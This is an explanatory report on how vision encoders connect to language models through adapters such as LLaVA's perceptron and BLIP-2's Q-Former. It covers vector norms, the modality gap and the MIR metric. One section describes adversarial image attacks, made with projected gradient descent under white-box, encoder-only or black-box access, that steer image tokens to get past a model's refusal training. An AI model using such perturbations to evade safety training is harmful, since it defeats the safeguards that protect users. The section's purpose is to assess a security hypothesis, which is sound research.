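# The representation gap between vision encoders and language models, and whether lightweight adapters can close it

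## How is a vision encoder joined to a language model, and what is the gap between them?

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and produces text in reply. People use such models to caption photographs, read charts and answer questions about pictures. Most contain two large, separately trained neural networks. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers), and a large language model, trained on text, produces the reply. An adapter, also called a connector or projector, is a much smaller network that converts the encoder's vectors into vectors the language model can take as input.

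*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known example, LLaVA, which joins the image encoder from OpenAI's CLIP to Vicuna, an open chat model. An improved version, LLaVA-1.5, followed the same year, and researchers still use it as a test bed.

### From pixels to an answer

LLaVA-1.5 takes an image at 336 by 336 pixels. Its encoder, a vision transformer, cuts the image into square patches 14 pixels on a side, which gives 24 rows of 24, or 576 patches. As Vo (2026) describes in *From Pixels to Prompts*, encoders of this kind flatten each patch into a list of pixel values and multiply it by a learned matrix to get a starting vector. A stack of transformer layers then mixes information between patches, so that the vector for a patch of a dog's fur comes to depend on the rest of the dog. The resulting encoder features form a matrix V, with one row per patch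 and, in this model, 1,024 numbers per row.

One reason the language model cannot take V directly is that its own vectors have a different length (4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna). The adapter P converts V into Z = P(V), whose rows are the image tokens. In the first LLaVA, P was a single matrix. For LLaVA-1.5, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, replaced it with a two-layer perceptron, which is two matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them. Both versions apply the same weights to each patch separately, so 576 patches give 576 image tokens. Other adapters, such as the Q-Former, pool the patches into fewer tokens.

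The user's question takes a shorter route. The language model splits it into text tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks each one up in a table of learned vectors. These are the text embeddings, E. The program then places the two sequences end to end, [Z; E], and runs the language model on the whole. In the notation of Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, which the symbols here mostly follow, the probability of an answer a, given image x and question q, is

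p(a | x, q) = f(a | [Z; E]),

where f is the language model. Nothing in f marks the rows of Z as foreign. There is one difference that the formula hides, though. A text embedding is always one of the entries in the table, of which Vicuna has 32,000, while an image token can be any point in the 4,096-dimensional space.

From here on the image tokens and the text embeddings go through the same machinery. Each position in the sequence carries a vector h, and each layer changes it by addition:

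h ← h + Attention(norm(h)), then h ← h + MLP(norm(h)).

The running sum is called the residual stream. Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. For each position, the layer compares a query vector with the key vectors at that position and earlier ones, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted average of the value vectors to the residual stream. The MLP, a small two-layer network, then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an output matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. It picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats. The image can therefore affect the answer only through attention from text positions to image positions.

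### What each part was trained to do

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images with captions from the web. CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text. Each gives one vector per item, scaled to length one. In a batch of N pairs, with image vectors u and caption vectors t, the loss for image i is

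−log [ exp(uᵢ·tᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uᵢ·tⱼ/τ) ],

and there is a matching term for each caption. The loss falls when an image lies closer in angle to its own caption than to the other N − 1. The temperature τ, which training also adjusts, controls how heavily small differences count. SigLIP, from Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, drops the competition within the batch and treats every possible pair as a separate yes-or-no question: do this image and this caption belong together?

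Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained DINOv2 without text. They assembled 142 million images by visual similarity, using no captions or other metadata, and trained a "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher", a slowly updated average of the student itself. One part of the loss compares the two networks' outputs for different crops of an image. Another compares their outputs for patches hidden only from the student. The language model learned to predict each text token from the ones before it, in Vicuna's case without any images.

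CLIP's training on captions may give it a head start in what its features contain, but not in their format. CLIP processed the captions with its own text encoder, which has 63 million parameters in its base size, and LLaVA discards that encoder. CLIP's loss also applied to only one summary vector per image, after a final projection. LLaVA instead uses the grid of patch vectors from before that projection, which were trained only through their contribution to the summary vector.

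A more general reason to expect no match is that networks trained separately have no common coordinate system, even if they represent much the same things. CLIP's loss depends only on the angles between vectors, so applying the same rotation to every image and caption vector leaves the loss unchanged. The direction that represents "dog" is therefore arbitrary and can differ between training runs. Rotating all of a language model's embeddings also leaves its outputs unchanged if the matrices that read from and write to the residual stream are adjusted to match. Language models from different families do not share a coordinate system either. Lee and colleagues took the 95,369 tokens common to the Kimi and Qwen3 models and fitted the best linear map, plus a shift, from one set of embeddings to the other. On validation tokens, 77 to 89% of the squared error remained. A linear map would have undone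 a rotation, so rotation alone cannot explain the mismatch.

### The two training stages

Developers usually train the adapter in two stages. In the first, they freeze the encoder and the language model and train only the adapter, P, on captioned images. The language model receives the image tokens and a request for a brief description, and the loss is the negative log-probability of the true caption. Gradients pass back through the frozen language model to update the adapter. LLaVA used 595,000 image-caption pairs for this stage, and LLaVA-1.5 used 558,000. Liu and colleagues compared the stage to training a visual tokenizer that suits the frozen language model. It seems to need less data than it usually gets. In *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs*, Gröger, Ouerghemi and colleagues (2026) found that 10 to 20% of the 558,000 captions gave most of the later benefit.

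The second stage trains the adapter and the language model together on instructions, such as questions about an image with worked answers. LLaVA used 158,000 of these, which GPT-4 wrote from captions and lists of object positions, without access to the images. LLaVA-1.5 extended the set to 665,000 with academic question-answering data. LLaVA's encoder stays frozen throughout, and some researchers still follow that recipe exactly. *Byte Language Models* (2026) joins a frozen SigLIP 2 encoder to new language models this way, with a learning rate fifty times smaller in the second stage than in the first. Larger projects tend to train the encoder as well. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL does, according to the summary in *A failure of Imagination* (2026), and Lee and colleagues describe updating encoder and language model together as the current norm.

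In both stages, the loss is computed only on text. Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025) point out in *Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models* that image tokens therefore get only indirect supervision. Their example is the caption "A photo of a group of people holding a large flag", which gives training little reason to preserve the flag's colour or the number of people. The loss also has no term for the distance between Z and E. Training pushes the image tokens towards whatever makes the right words more likely, and if vectors quite unlike text embeddings do that well enough, the loss does not pull them any closer.

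Researchers join vision encoders and language models that do not fit together mostly because the trained parts already exist. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (Bordes, Pang and colleagues, 2024) notes that learning a mapping between trained models often takes less computation than training encoders from scratch. The difference is large. LLaVA-1.5 took about 6 hours for the first stage of training and 20 for the second on eight A100 graphics processors, while the SigLIP 2 encoder alone trained on 40 billion image–text samples.

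The latest evidence suggests that training the encoder separately does not produce a better model. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained every component themselves on common data and counted the computation of all stages. An encoder trained from scratch together with the language model did as well on visual questions as a pretrained one. More pretraining of the encoder improved image classification but not question answering, even when the computation it used was left out of the comparison. Moonshot's Kimi K3 already trains its encoder from scratch with the language model. Other recent systems have no encoder. Gemma 4 12B Unified and Inkling, for example, pass projected image patches straight into the language model (*How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, 2026). Brown and colleagues found that this design did worse on visual questions,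 even after they enlarged the language model by as many parameters as the encoder had. However, they report that most models use a pretrained encoder, and the mismatch arises in those models.

### Three things called a "modality gap"

The literature on this mismatch is harder to read than it should be, because "modality gap" has at least three meanings.

The oldest of these gaps concerns CLIP by itself. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, observed that CLIP's image and caption vectors occupy separate regions of the space they are meant to share. They traced this to initialisation, since an untrained network's outputs lie in a narrow cone and two networks produce two different cones, and to the contrastive loss, which keeps the cones apart. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, attributed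 more of the gap to the loss. They gave two encoders identical starting weights and fed them differently distorted views of the same handwritten digits. There was no gap at the start and only one modality, but training at low temperatures still separated the outputs. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reached a similar conclusion and proposed the name "contrastive gap". *BiCLIP* (2026) reports that SigLIP has one too. This report calls it the contrastive modality gap.

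A different gap lies between Z, the image tokens that leave the adapter, and E, the text vectors on which the language model was trained. The two sets of vectors can differ in length, direction and how they spread through the space. This is the representation gap, the subject of this report. It does not follow from the contrastive modality gap, because CLIP's caption vectors play no part in a LLaVA-style model, and an encoder such as DINOv2, which never had a text side, still needs an adapter. Some papers conflate the two gaps. In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) study PaliGemma, an adapter-based model, but say in their review of earlier work that the gap emerges at random initialisation. Liang and colleagues gave that explanation for CLIP's pair of encoders, and it does not automatically apply when an adapter is trained to produce inputs for an already trained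 language model.

Finally, some papers use "gap" to mean a difference in behaviour. *TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) replaced words in exam questions with pictures of the same things and tested 42 models. Accuracy fell in all of them, by 4.2 to 47.4 percentage points and by 19.6 on average. The loss was much smaller when the inserted images showed the written word instead of the object, so most of it came from difficulty recognising natural images, not from sending information through the visual route. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) finds that models skip their step-by-step reasoning when text is presented as pixels. Light fine-tuning on reasoning examples, with no change to the architecture, raised accuracy on such images to the level of ordinary text or above it. A behavioural gap can thus have causes and remedies that have little to do with the geometry of image tokens.

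### Adversarial images and the security claim

An adversarial image is one that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model misreads it or behaves in a way its makers tried to prevent. A perturbation budget usually defines how large the change can be. A digital image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and a budget of 8/255 allows each value to move up or down by at most eight steps, about 3% of the range, which people rarely notice. This still leaves the attacker a lot of freedom, because an image of 336 by 336 pixels has 338,688 colour values and the attacker can choose the change to each one.

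Attackers commonly choose them with projected gradient descent. They compute how a small change in each pixel value would affect the model's output, move all the values a little in the direction that helps the attack, trim whatever exceeds the budget, and repeat. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes an attack of this type on a LLaVA model. This attack requires the weights of the whole system (white-box access). The method in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) uses only the vision encoder's weights, which is realistic because many systems reuse a few public encoders. An attacker with no weights at all (black-box access) can still send trial images to the target, or make an image using another model and hope that it also works on the target.

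Researchers generally agree that connecting images to a language model gives attackers more ways to attack it. *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* (2026) repeats a standard list of targets, which includes either modality and the interface between them. The claim to be tested is that the adapter, which forms this interface, achieves only an approximate match, so image tokens fall in regions of the language model's input space that text never occupied. On this account, the model's training, including its training to refuse harmful requests, has little effect in those regions, and an adversarial image works by steering tokens into them. If so, the representation gap is itself a vulnerability, and narrowing it should make models safer.

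Some of the support for this idea comes from work on a related problem, CLIP's weakness under adversarial attack. *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment* (2025) attributes part of that weakness to misalignment between images and text. Its method projects attacked image vectors onto the subspace spanned by text, then refines the match. This raised accuracy under projected gradient descent attacks by 6.7% on average across ImageNet and its variants. However, the paper uses CLIP as a classifier, with no adapter or language model.

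A simpler explanation is that an attack may succeed because the encoder is fragile, with the adapter only passing the corrupted features along. Small perturbations fooled image classifiers long before anyone attached a language model to one. If this explanation is right, even a perfect match between Z and E would not prevent such an attack, because the language model would still receive features that misrepresent the image. Telling the two explanations apart takes experiments that vary the gap while holding the encoder fixed, or that compare attacks on the encoder with attacks on the components after it.

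## How do image features and text embeddings differ?

The simplest difference is length, or norm. The norm of a vector h, written ‖h‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. *The Unseen Bias* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2025) measured norms on both sides of the adapter, using 1,000 samples from three image benchmarks. Encoder features had average norms of 29 for CLIP, 59 for SigLIP 2, and 72 for both SigLIP and MoonViT, the encoder in Moonshot's KimiVL. Text embeddings had average norms of 0.80 in Qwen2.5-7B, 1.09 in Llama-3.2-3B and 1.38 in Qwen3-8B.

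An adapter could easily remove this difference, since it can multiply its output by any constant. In practice it often leaves most of it in place, as the average lengths in four complete models show:

| Model | Encoder features | Image tokens after the adapter | Text embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 28.7 | 40.0 | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3,484 | 56.9 | 0.86 |
| KimiVL | 138 | 4.8 | 0.85 |
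| GLM-4.1V | 47.4 | 4.6 | 0.80 |

LLaVA's adapter makes the vectors longer. Their lengths also vary widely (standard deviation 45.6), so some image tokens are far longer than average. The other three adapters contain a normalisation layer, which rescales vectors to a standard size, but the lengths of their outputs still differ from one another by a factor of more than ten, so including such a layer does not by itself determine output length.

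*LatentLens* (2026) reports the same pattern for all nine combinations of three encoders and three language models. Image tokens had larger norms than text tokens, often by a factor of 10 to 100, and a few had norms above 100,000. Image token norms were much larger with LLaMA3 and Qwen2 than with OLMo, so the scale depends partly on the language model the adapter was trained for. One of the encoders, DINOv2, was trained without captions, so caption training is not what makes the norms large.

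These lengths put ordinary image tokens well outside the region that text embeddings occupy. The longest vector in Qwen2.5-VL's embedding table, the marker that closes an image, has a norm of 2.15, and the average image token is 26 times longer than that. Because even unaltered photographs produce inputs outside the text region, showing that adversarial images do too is not enough to support the security claim.

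### Why length matters inside the language model

Most current language models normalise the input to each attention or MLP step but not the residual stream itself, an arrangement called pre-norm that makes deep networks easier to train. A common form of the normalisation is

norm(h) = g · h / √(‖h‖²/D),

where D is the number of entries in h and g is a learned multiplier for each entry. Doubling h leaves norm(h) unchanged. Attention and the MLP therefore respond to a token's direction and ignore its length, and the update they produce is about the same size for a long vector as for a short one. That update makes less difference to the long vector.

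Li and colleagues turn this into a formula. Let C be the length of the update and φ the angle between the update and h. The part of the update that lies along h, C cos φ, only changes the length. The part at right angles, C sin φ, turns the vector. The new vector thus extends ‖h‖ + C cos φ in the old direction and C sin φ sideways, and it has turned by an angle θ for which

tan θ = C sin φ / (‖h‖ + C cos φ).

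Suppose an update has norm C = 1 and is perpendicular to the token's vector (φ = 90°). It turns a text vector of norm 1.08 by about 43°, but an image token of norm 40 by 1.4°. An image token at KimiVL's average norm of 4.8 turns by about 12°. Later layers get most of their information from a vector's direction, so image tokens with large norms should change meaning slowly as they pass through the model.

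The formula assumes that C and φ are the same for every token in a layer, which may not hold in real models. *OScaR* (2026) shows that in some multimodal models, attention's value vectors differ in length between image and text tokens, so the size of the update could differ too. Measurements still support the main prediction. Li and colleagues compared each token's direction in consecutive layers and found that image tokens changed less than text tokens in all the models of this type. The difference was larger in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, which have the longest image token vectors, than in KimiVL and the GLM model. *Implicit Multimodal Alignment* (Shukor and Cord, 2024) had already reported a similar pattern in frozen language models, where text vectors changed sharply in the first layers while image, video and audio tokens changed little throughout.

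Ovis 2.5 looks like a counterexample. Its table of visual "words" has an average norm of 64.00, against 1.38 for its text embeddings, yet its image and text tokens turn at similar rates. Li and colleagues suggest that a discrete visual vocabulary may prevent the slow turning. A simpler explanation may be that the image tokens are much shorter than the table's entries. Vectors of 4,096 independent random numbers with variance one have an average norm of 64 with a standard deviation of 0.71. Li and colleagues report the same figures for the table, so its entries may have hardly changed from random starting values. Ovis builds each image token as a weighted average of entries, and averaging vectors that point in unrelated directions shortens them. If the tokens that enter the language model are that much shorter, Ovis is only weak evidence against the formula.

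Li and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that the unequal speeds weaken attention between words and the parts of the image they refer to. They assume that layers turn vectors in random directions, in which case the expected cosine similarity between an image token and a text token shrinks at each layer by the factor cos θ(image) × cos θ(text). They prove that this factor is largest when the two angles are equal, provided that the product of their tangents stays fixed. But shortening the image tokens to the length of text tokens changes that product. With the numbers above, both kinds of token would turn by 43°, and the factor would fall from 0.73 to 0.54, so by the paper's own formula similarity would shrink faster. Trained layers also do not turn vectors at random, so the case for matching the lengths depends on experimental results.

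### Matching the lengths

As a remedy, Li and colleagues propose adding a normalisation layer (LayerNorm) after the adapter. Its output has a norm of about g√D, where g is the layer's multiplier and D is the number of values per vector. They set the initial g so that this norm equals the average norm of the text embeddings. For Llama-3.2-3B, where D is 3,072, the initial g is about 0.02. Such a small multiplier also shrinks the gradients that flow back to the adapter and encoder, so a second version of the method scales them up again.

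They tested both versions in the LLaVA-1.5 design with a SigLIP encoder. With Llama-3.2-3B, the average over nine benchmarks rose from 59.0 to 62.0 with the simple version and to 61.3 with rescaled gradients. The simple version's largest gain was on MMLU, a text-only exam, where the score rose from 45.2 to 53.2. Scores rose by 4.9 points on OCRBench, which tests reading text in images, but by only 0.8 on MMBench, a general test of image understanding. Qwen2.5-7B benefited less. The simple version lowered its MMBench score by 1.2 points, while rescaled gradients raised it by 0.9. All the runs used the same random seed, so differences of a point or less may be noise, but the gains with Llama are too large and widespread to dismiss.

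The starting value of g mattered because training did not reach the shorter scale from the usual value of 1, which gives vectors of length 55 for this language model. After the first training stage, g still averaged 0.96. When g started at 0.02, it rose to 0.04, which leaves image tokens about twice as long as text embeddings. Li and colleagues take the accompanying change in turning speed as a sign that some difference between image and text may be useful.

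### Direction and spread

Researchers usually compare the directions of two vectors using cosine similarity, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions almost always have a cosine similarity close to 0, but the outputs of neural networks are much less spread out. Liang and colleagues compared 5,000 outputs from each of three trained networks and found an average cosine similarity of 0.56 for an image classifier, 0.47 for CLIP's image encoder and 0.51 for its text encoder. Researchers call such a concentrated set of vectors a cone. In an untrained version of the classifier, the average was 0.99. The nonlinear functions between layers seem to cause this concentration, because random networks without them showed little of it.

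Image and text tokens also occupy different cones inside a language model. Shukor and Cord found that tokens of each kind resembled one another much more than they resembled the other kind, and that video and audio had their own cones. They compared the average vector of each example in Vicuna, and token-by-token comparisons gave similar results.

Vectors that lie in a cone have a mean that is not zero. For vectors of length one, the average cosine over all pairs equals the squared length of their mean, so an average cosine of 0.5 implies a mean of length about 0.7. *PRISM* (2025) measured the mean of visual features in each dimension for five combinations of language model and encoder. Features from CLIP and SigLIP encoders had a large common offset, whereas evenly spread features would have a mean close to zero. Because the offset is the same for every image, it carries no information about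 any particular one.

What remains after subtracting the mean is the spread, which the covariance matrix describes. If the rows of X are n centred vectors, the matrix is

Σ = XᵀX / (n − 1).

Its diagonal holds the variance of each dimension, and the other entries record how pairs of dimensions vary together. The singular values of X, written σ₁, σ₂ and so on from the largest down, give the spread along a set of perpendicular directions. *MLLM-Microscope* (2026) uses them to define anisotropy as σ₁² / Σₖσₖ², the share of all variance that lies along the single widest direction. *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (2025) gives a formula for effective rank, which estimates how many directions the vectors really use:

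effective rank = exp(−Σₖ pₖ log pₖ), where pₖ = σₖ / Σⱼσⱼ.

Points that spread equally in ten directions have an effective rank of 10. If they spread in only two directions, with singular values of 3 and 1, the effective rank is about 1.8 and the anisotropy is 0.9. A matrix can therefore have thousands of columns even when its points lie close to a line.

Both measures can overestimate complexity when vectors lie on a curved surface. A coiled wire extends in three directions, but a single number can specify any position along it. Intrinsic dimension is the count of such numbers, and it can be estimated using only close neighbours. *MLLM-Microscope* follows a method that compares each vector's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the fraction of points for which the ratio of the second distance to the first exceeds μ is μ^(−d), so d can be estimated from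 the observed ratios.

*Architecture-Dependent Fusion Pathways in MLLMs* (2026) finds that in Cambrian, an adapter-based model that joins pretrained vision encoders to a language model, the intrinsic dimension of image tokens stays low through the early layers and rises only later. The paper suggests that the tokens at first keep the compact structure of the encoder's output. In EVE, which has no separately trained vision encoder, the intrinsic dimension rises earlier, without an initial plateau. This difference is consistent with image tokens changing direction slowly at first in adapter-based models, but Cambrian and EVE differ in too many ways to attribute it to the length of the token vectors.

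### The Modality Integration Rate

A single number that combines these differences would let developers judge an adapter before the expensive second stage of training. Huang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering Cross-Modal Alignment in Large Vision-Language Models with Modality Integration Rate*, proposed one, known as MIR. At each layer k of the language model, they compute the mean μ and covariance Σ of the image tokens (v) and of the text tokens (t). The distance between the two sets is

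Fₖ = ‖μᵥ − μₜ‖² + Tr(Σᵥ + Σₜ − 2(ΣᵥΣₜ)^½),

and MIR = log Σₖ Fₖ. The first term of Fₖ is the squared distance between the centres of the two clouds. The second compares their shapes (Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix). In one dimension it reduces to the squared difference between the two standard deviations, and it is zero when the covariances are equal.

Huang and colleagues prepare the vectors in two steps that affect the result. They first divide every vector in a layer by the average norm of that layer's text tokens, because norms grow with depth. Text tokens then have an average norm of 1, and image tokens keep their norm relative to text. The researchers also discard tokens with extreme outlier norms. The standard inputs are 100 images and a set of news articles unrelated to the images.

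In experiments with LLaVA-1.5, models with a lower MIR after the first training stage usually performed better after the second. The improvement was often small. For example, lower learning rates reduced MIR from 3.18 to 2.81, while the average score on seven benchmarks rose from 59.5 to 60.0. Training the language model as well as the adapter in the first stage brought a bigger improvement, from 64.0 to 65.9 on nine benchmarks, as MIR fell from 3.00 to 2.66. MIR also correlates with how often models give unsafe answers.

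MIR has several limitations, mainly that it does not measure whether image tokens have the right meaning. Replacing the correct captions with unrelated news text barely changes the score. Huang and colleagues present this as an advantage because any images and texts can be used for the measurement. But if an adapter swapped the tokens for photographs of dogs with those for photographs of cats, MIR would stay the same because the overall distribution of image tokens would not change.

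Vector length also affects MIR very strongly. If image tokens are 37 times as long as text tokens at some layer, as the input figures for LLaVA-1.5 would imply, then Fₖ is at least about 1,300 there, regardless of the vectors' directions. The distance is greatest in the shallow layers, which therefore dominate the sum. An adapter could lower its MIR considerably just by producing shorter vectors. Discarding outliers also removes the few extremely long tokens that LLaVA-style models produce. Finally, a mean and covariance cannot describe clouds with several clusters or curved shapes.

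Huang and colleagues used MIR to motivate a small correction called MoCa, which multiplies every entry of an image token by a learned number and adds another after each layer. In LLaVA-1.5, this lowered MIR from 3.37 to 3.16 and raised the average of nine benchmarks by 1.5 points. Almost half of the gain came from one benchmark, MMStar, and the score on another, MME, fell. As with the extra LayerNorm, changing the scale and offset helps somewhat, which suggests that part of the representation gap is simple enough for a small correction to remove.

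### What causes the contrastive modality gap?

CLIP's own gap cannot be a difference in vector length, because its final image and caption vectors all have length one. Liang and colleagues measured the gap as the distance between the mean image vector and the mean caption vector, which is 0.82 in CLIP. This gap is separate from the representation gap, but research on it is useful here because researchers have done more to separate its causes and test what happens when they deliberately close it.

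Initialisation explains part of the gap between image and text embeddings. Liang and colleagues trained small versions of CLIP from scratch. With ordinary initialisation, which put the two encoders' outputs in separate cones, the distance between them grew from 1.19 to 1.30 during training. When the researchers first rotated the caption vectors to overlap with the image vectors, the distance grew from 0.04 to 0.75. A separated start therefore makes the final gap larger, but a gap forms without one.

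The loss and its temperature τ account for more of the gap. Liang and colleagues moved CLIP's clouds of image and text embeddings closer together or further apart. At CLIP's learned temperature of 0.01, the loss was lowest at the original distance. At higher temperatures, closing the gap gave a lower loss, and fine-tuning CLIP at 0.1 or 1 narrowed or closed it. A low temperature heavily penalizes an image for lying closer to a wrong caption than to its own, and moving the clouds apart limits this penalty. In a simulation with six pairs, the loss no longer pushed the clouds apart once the researchers removed two mismatched pairs.

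A gap can also form without mismatches. *It's Not a Modality Gap* reports an experiment with two copies of an image encoder, 2,048 pairs of identical images and no gap at the start. After training drove the loss to zero, a linear classifier could perfectly separate the two encoders' vectors. However, the centres of the two sets were only 0.06 apart, compared with 0.66 for CLIP after fine-tuning on photographs and captions. The contrastive loss alone may create a small gap, but this experiment is weak evidence that it creates the much larger one in CLIP.

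*Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) attributes the wide gap to captions containing less information than images. A caption such as "a dog on a beach" leaves out the breed, the weather and most of the background. The image encoder has no way to predict which details the caption will include, so it cannot place the image exactly where its caption lies. Once matching pairs are as close as they can get, training can lower the loss further only by pushing non-matching pairs apart. Because the loss compares images only with captions, this moves the two modalities away from each other.

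Schrodi and colleagues tested the idea by changing the captions but not the images. On synthetic pictures of digits that varied in colour, size and thickness, the gap shrank as captions mentioned more of these attributes. With complete captions, training closed the gap that had existed at the start. On 12 million real image-caption pairs, removing half or three-quarters of each caption widened the gap. The explanation also fits the findings about temperature. When they fine-tuned a model on shortened captions with the temperature τ fixed, the gap grew more than when the model could adjust τ. The gap seems to partly substitute for the temperature adjustment by making the model less certain about which caption belongs to an image.

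Yi, Douady and Chen dispute much of this in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (late 2025). They prove that with unlimited data in each batch, and encoders that can place vectors anywhere, the contrastive loss is lowest when there is no gap. The same holds if each modality must stay in a cone. A gap remains if the two modalities lie in different flat subspaces that leave some dimensions unused, and its size is then the smallest angle between those subspaces. They argue that this dimension collapse is the true origin of the gap, and they show that CLIP's vectors do leave dimensions unused.

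The result is compatible with the earlier experiments. Liang and colleagues moved whole groups of trained vectors together, while the proof allows each vector to move to its best position. The proof assumes the collapsed subspaces without explaining why training produces them, and sparse captions could well be one reason. Captions have the best evidence of the proposed causes because Schrodi and colleagues changed them directly and used real photographs. The experiment with identical images shows that captions cannot be the only cause.

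### Why closing a gap afterwards can do harm

Subtracting the average offset between CLIP's image and text embeddings lowered its accuracy, which suggests that the gap is more than a misplaced offset. Yi and colleagues added the difference between the two means to every image vector and rescaled the result to length one. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this reduced the angle between the centres from 75° to 7°, but accuracy fell from 89.0 to 81.0%. Accuracy also fell from 65.2 to 54.5% on CIFAR-100 and from 63.3 to 60.4% on ImageNet.

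A short calculation shows how this happens. CLIP classifies an image x by choosing the class caption t with the highest value of x·t. After a shift by Δ, the score becomes

(x + Δ)·t = x·t + Δ·t,

and rescaling the image vector does not change which caption wins. The shift has added a fixed bonus, Δ·t, to each class. The bonus is the same for every picture, so it contains no information about what any of them shows. It only favours the classes whose captions happen to point along Δ. Depending on which classes those are, accuracy can go down or up. Liang and colleagues found that a smaller gap raised accuracy on satellite images from 54.1 to 56.5%, while on CIFAR-10 a larger gap gave a slight improvement.

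Differences in how the image and text embeddings are arranged are harder to correct. For each class, Schrodi and colleagues ranked the other classes by closeness, once using average image vectors and once using caption vectors. They scored the disagreement between the two rankings from 0 to 1, where unrelated rankings would average 0.5. Most results for CLIP and SigLIP were very close to 0.5. Shifting one set of embeddings cannot make two such arrangements match. Deleting dimensions does not solve the problem either. Two dimensions are enough to separate CLIP's images from its captions perfectly, but setting the most divergent dimensions to zero caused a sharp drop in performance, which recovered only partly as more dimensions were set to zero.

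Yi and colleagues propose projecting both sets of embeddings onto their shared subspace. On CIFAR-10, this cut the angle to 5° and gave an accuracy of 86.4%, much better than the shift but still below the untouched model. Their proof that projection aligns the pairs assumes that images and captions have the same internal arrangement, and they acknowledge that CLIP's do not.

Across 98 models, Schrodi and colleagues found that a smaller gap went with better performance once they controlled for factors such as model size. Those factors explained why models with larger gaps performed slightly better before the controls. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment* that some separation is useful because certain dimensions specialise in visual texture or in the tone of language. Their evidence is modest. Deleting the 426 most image-dominated dimensions of a CLIP model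 reduced image classification accuracy from 77.6% to 75.0%, while deleting 426 random dimensions reduced it to 75.7%.

The extra LayerNorm and MoCa also shift and rescale vectors, but they do so while the model trains. The adapter and the language model can then adjust to the new positions, and the training loss penalises any change that makes the right words less likely. A correction applied to a finished model has neither safeguard. This is a reason to expect less from repairing a representation gap after training than from using adapters that avoid it from the start.

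## How does a Q-Former work, and what do other adapters do instead?

An adapter converts the encoder's vectors into a form that the language model can use, and it can also reduce their number. LLaVA's adapters only convert the vectors, so they produce one image token per patch. The Q-Former, short for Querying Transformer, does both. *BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced it to connect a frozen encoder to a frozen language model, so only the adapter is trained. The Q-Former has 188 million parameters, about nine times as many as LLaVA-1.5's two-layer perceptron.

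### From 257 image features to 32 vectors

One of the encoders in BLIP-2 is a CLIP vision transformer that takes images at 224 by 224 pixels. It cuts each image into 256 patches and adds one summary vector, so the feature matrix V has 257 rows of 1,024 numbers. The Q-Former starts from 32 vectors of its own, called queries, each with 768 numbers, rather than converting the rows of V one by one. The queries are parameters that training adjusts, like the network's weights, and after training the Q-Former starts from the same 32 for every image.

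The queries pass through the 12 transformer blocks of BERT-base, a language model that Google released in 2018, and Li and colleagues started training from BERT's weights. In each block, self-attention first mixes the 32 vectors, so what one query has collected can affect what another collects next. In every other block, cross-attention then brings in the image. If the rows of H are the 32 vectors, a single attention head computes

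H ← H + softmax(HA(VB)ᵀ / √d) VC,

where A, B and C are learned matrices and d is the length of the vectors being compared (the formula leaves out normalisation). This is ordinary attention, except that the keys and values come from the image features. The softmax produces a table of weights with 32 rows and 257 columns, so each query receives its own weighted average of the image. A query that matches faces, say, could draw on the top left of one photograph and the centre of another. Each block ends with an MLP. BERT has no cross-attention layers, so these start from random weights.

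After the last block, the 32 vectors form a matrix R, and a linear layer converts them into image tokens, Z = RW + b. For the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, W has 768 rows and 4,096 columns. BERT normalises its vectors at the end of each block, which limits the length of each image token, but the design does not tie that length to the length of text embeddings.

The cross-attention formula gives the same result if the rows of V are shuffled, so the Q-Former gets positional information only if the encoder has recorded it in the features. Each Q-Former output can also summarise any part of the image, whereas in LLaVA-1.5 the first image token comes from the top left patch.

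The Q-Former also processes text, which its training requires. Text tokens go through the same self-attention layers as the queries but have their own MLPs and skip cross-attention. In a network of BERT's size, these text MLPs have about 57 million parameters and the table of word vectors has about 23 million. The versions attached to a language model need neither, which is why Li and colleagues list 188 million parameters for the whole Q-Former but only 103 to 108 million trained parameters for those versions.

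### The first training stage

In the first stage, Li and colleagues trained the Q-Former without a large language model, using a frozen encoder's features and 129 million captioned images. They wanted the queries to learn to extract the visual information that captions describe. For each web image, they generated ten synthetic captions, ranked these and the original by their CLIP similarity to the image, and kept the best two.

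Training combines three objectives, each of which needs a different attention mask. A mask specifies which positions can pass information to which others. It sets blocked attention scores to minus infinity, so their softmax weights are zero.

The contrastive objective resembles CLIP's. The Q-Former produces one summary vector for the caption, compares it with each of the 32 query outputs, and uses the highest similarity as the score for the image and caption. The mask blocks all attention between queries and text. Without it, the queries could copy information from the caption, and the two sides would match regardless of what the picture showed. Because only the highest similarity counts, only one query output per pair gets a direct training signal from this objective.

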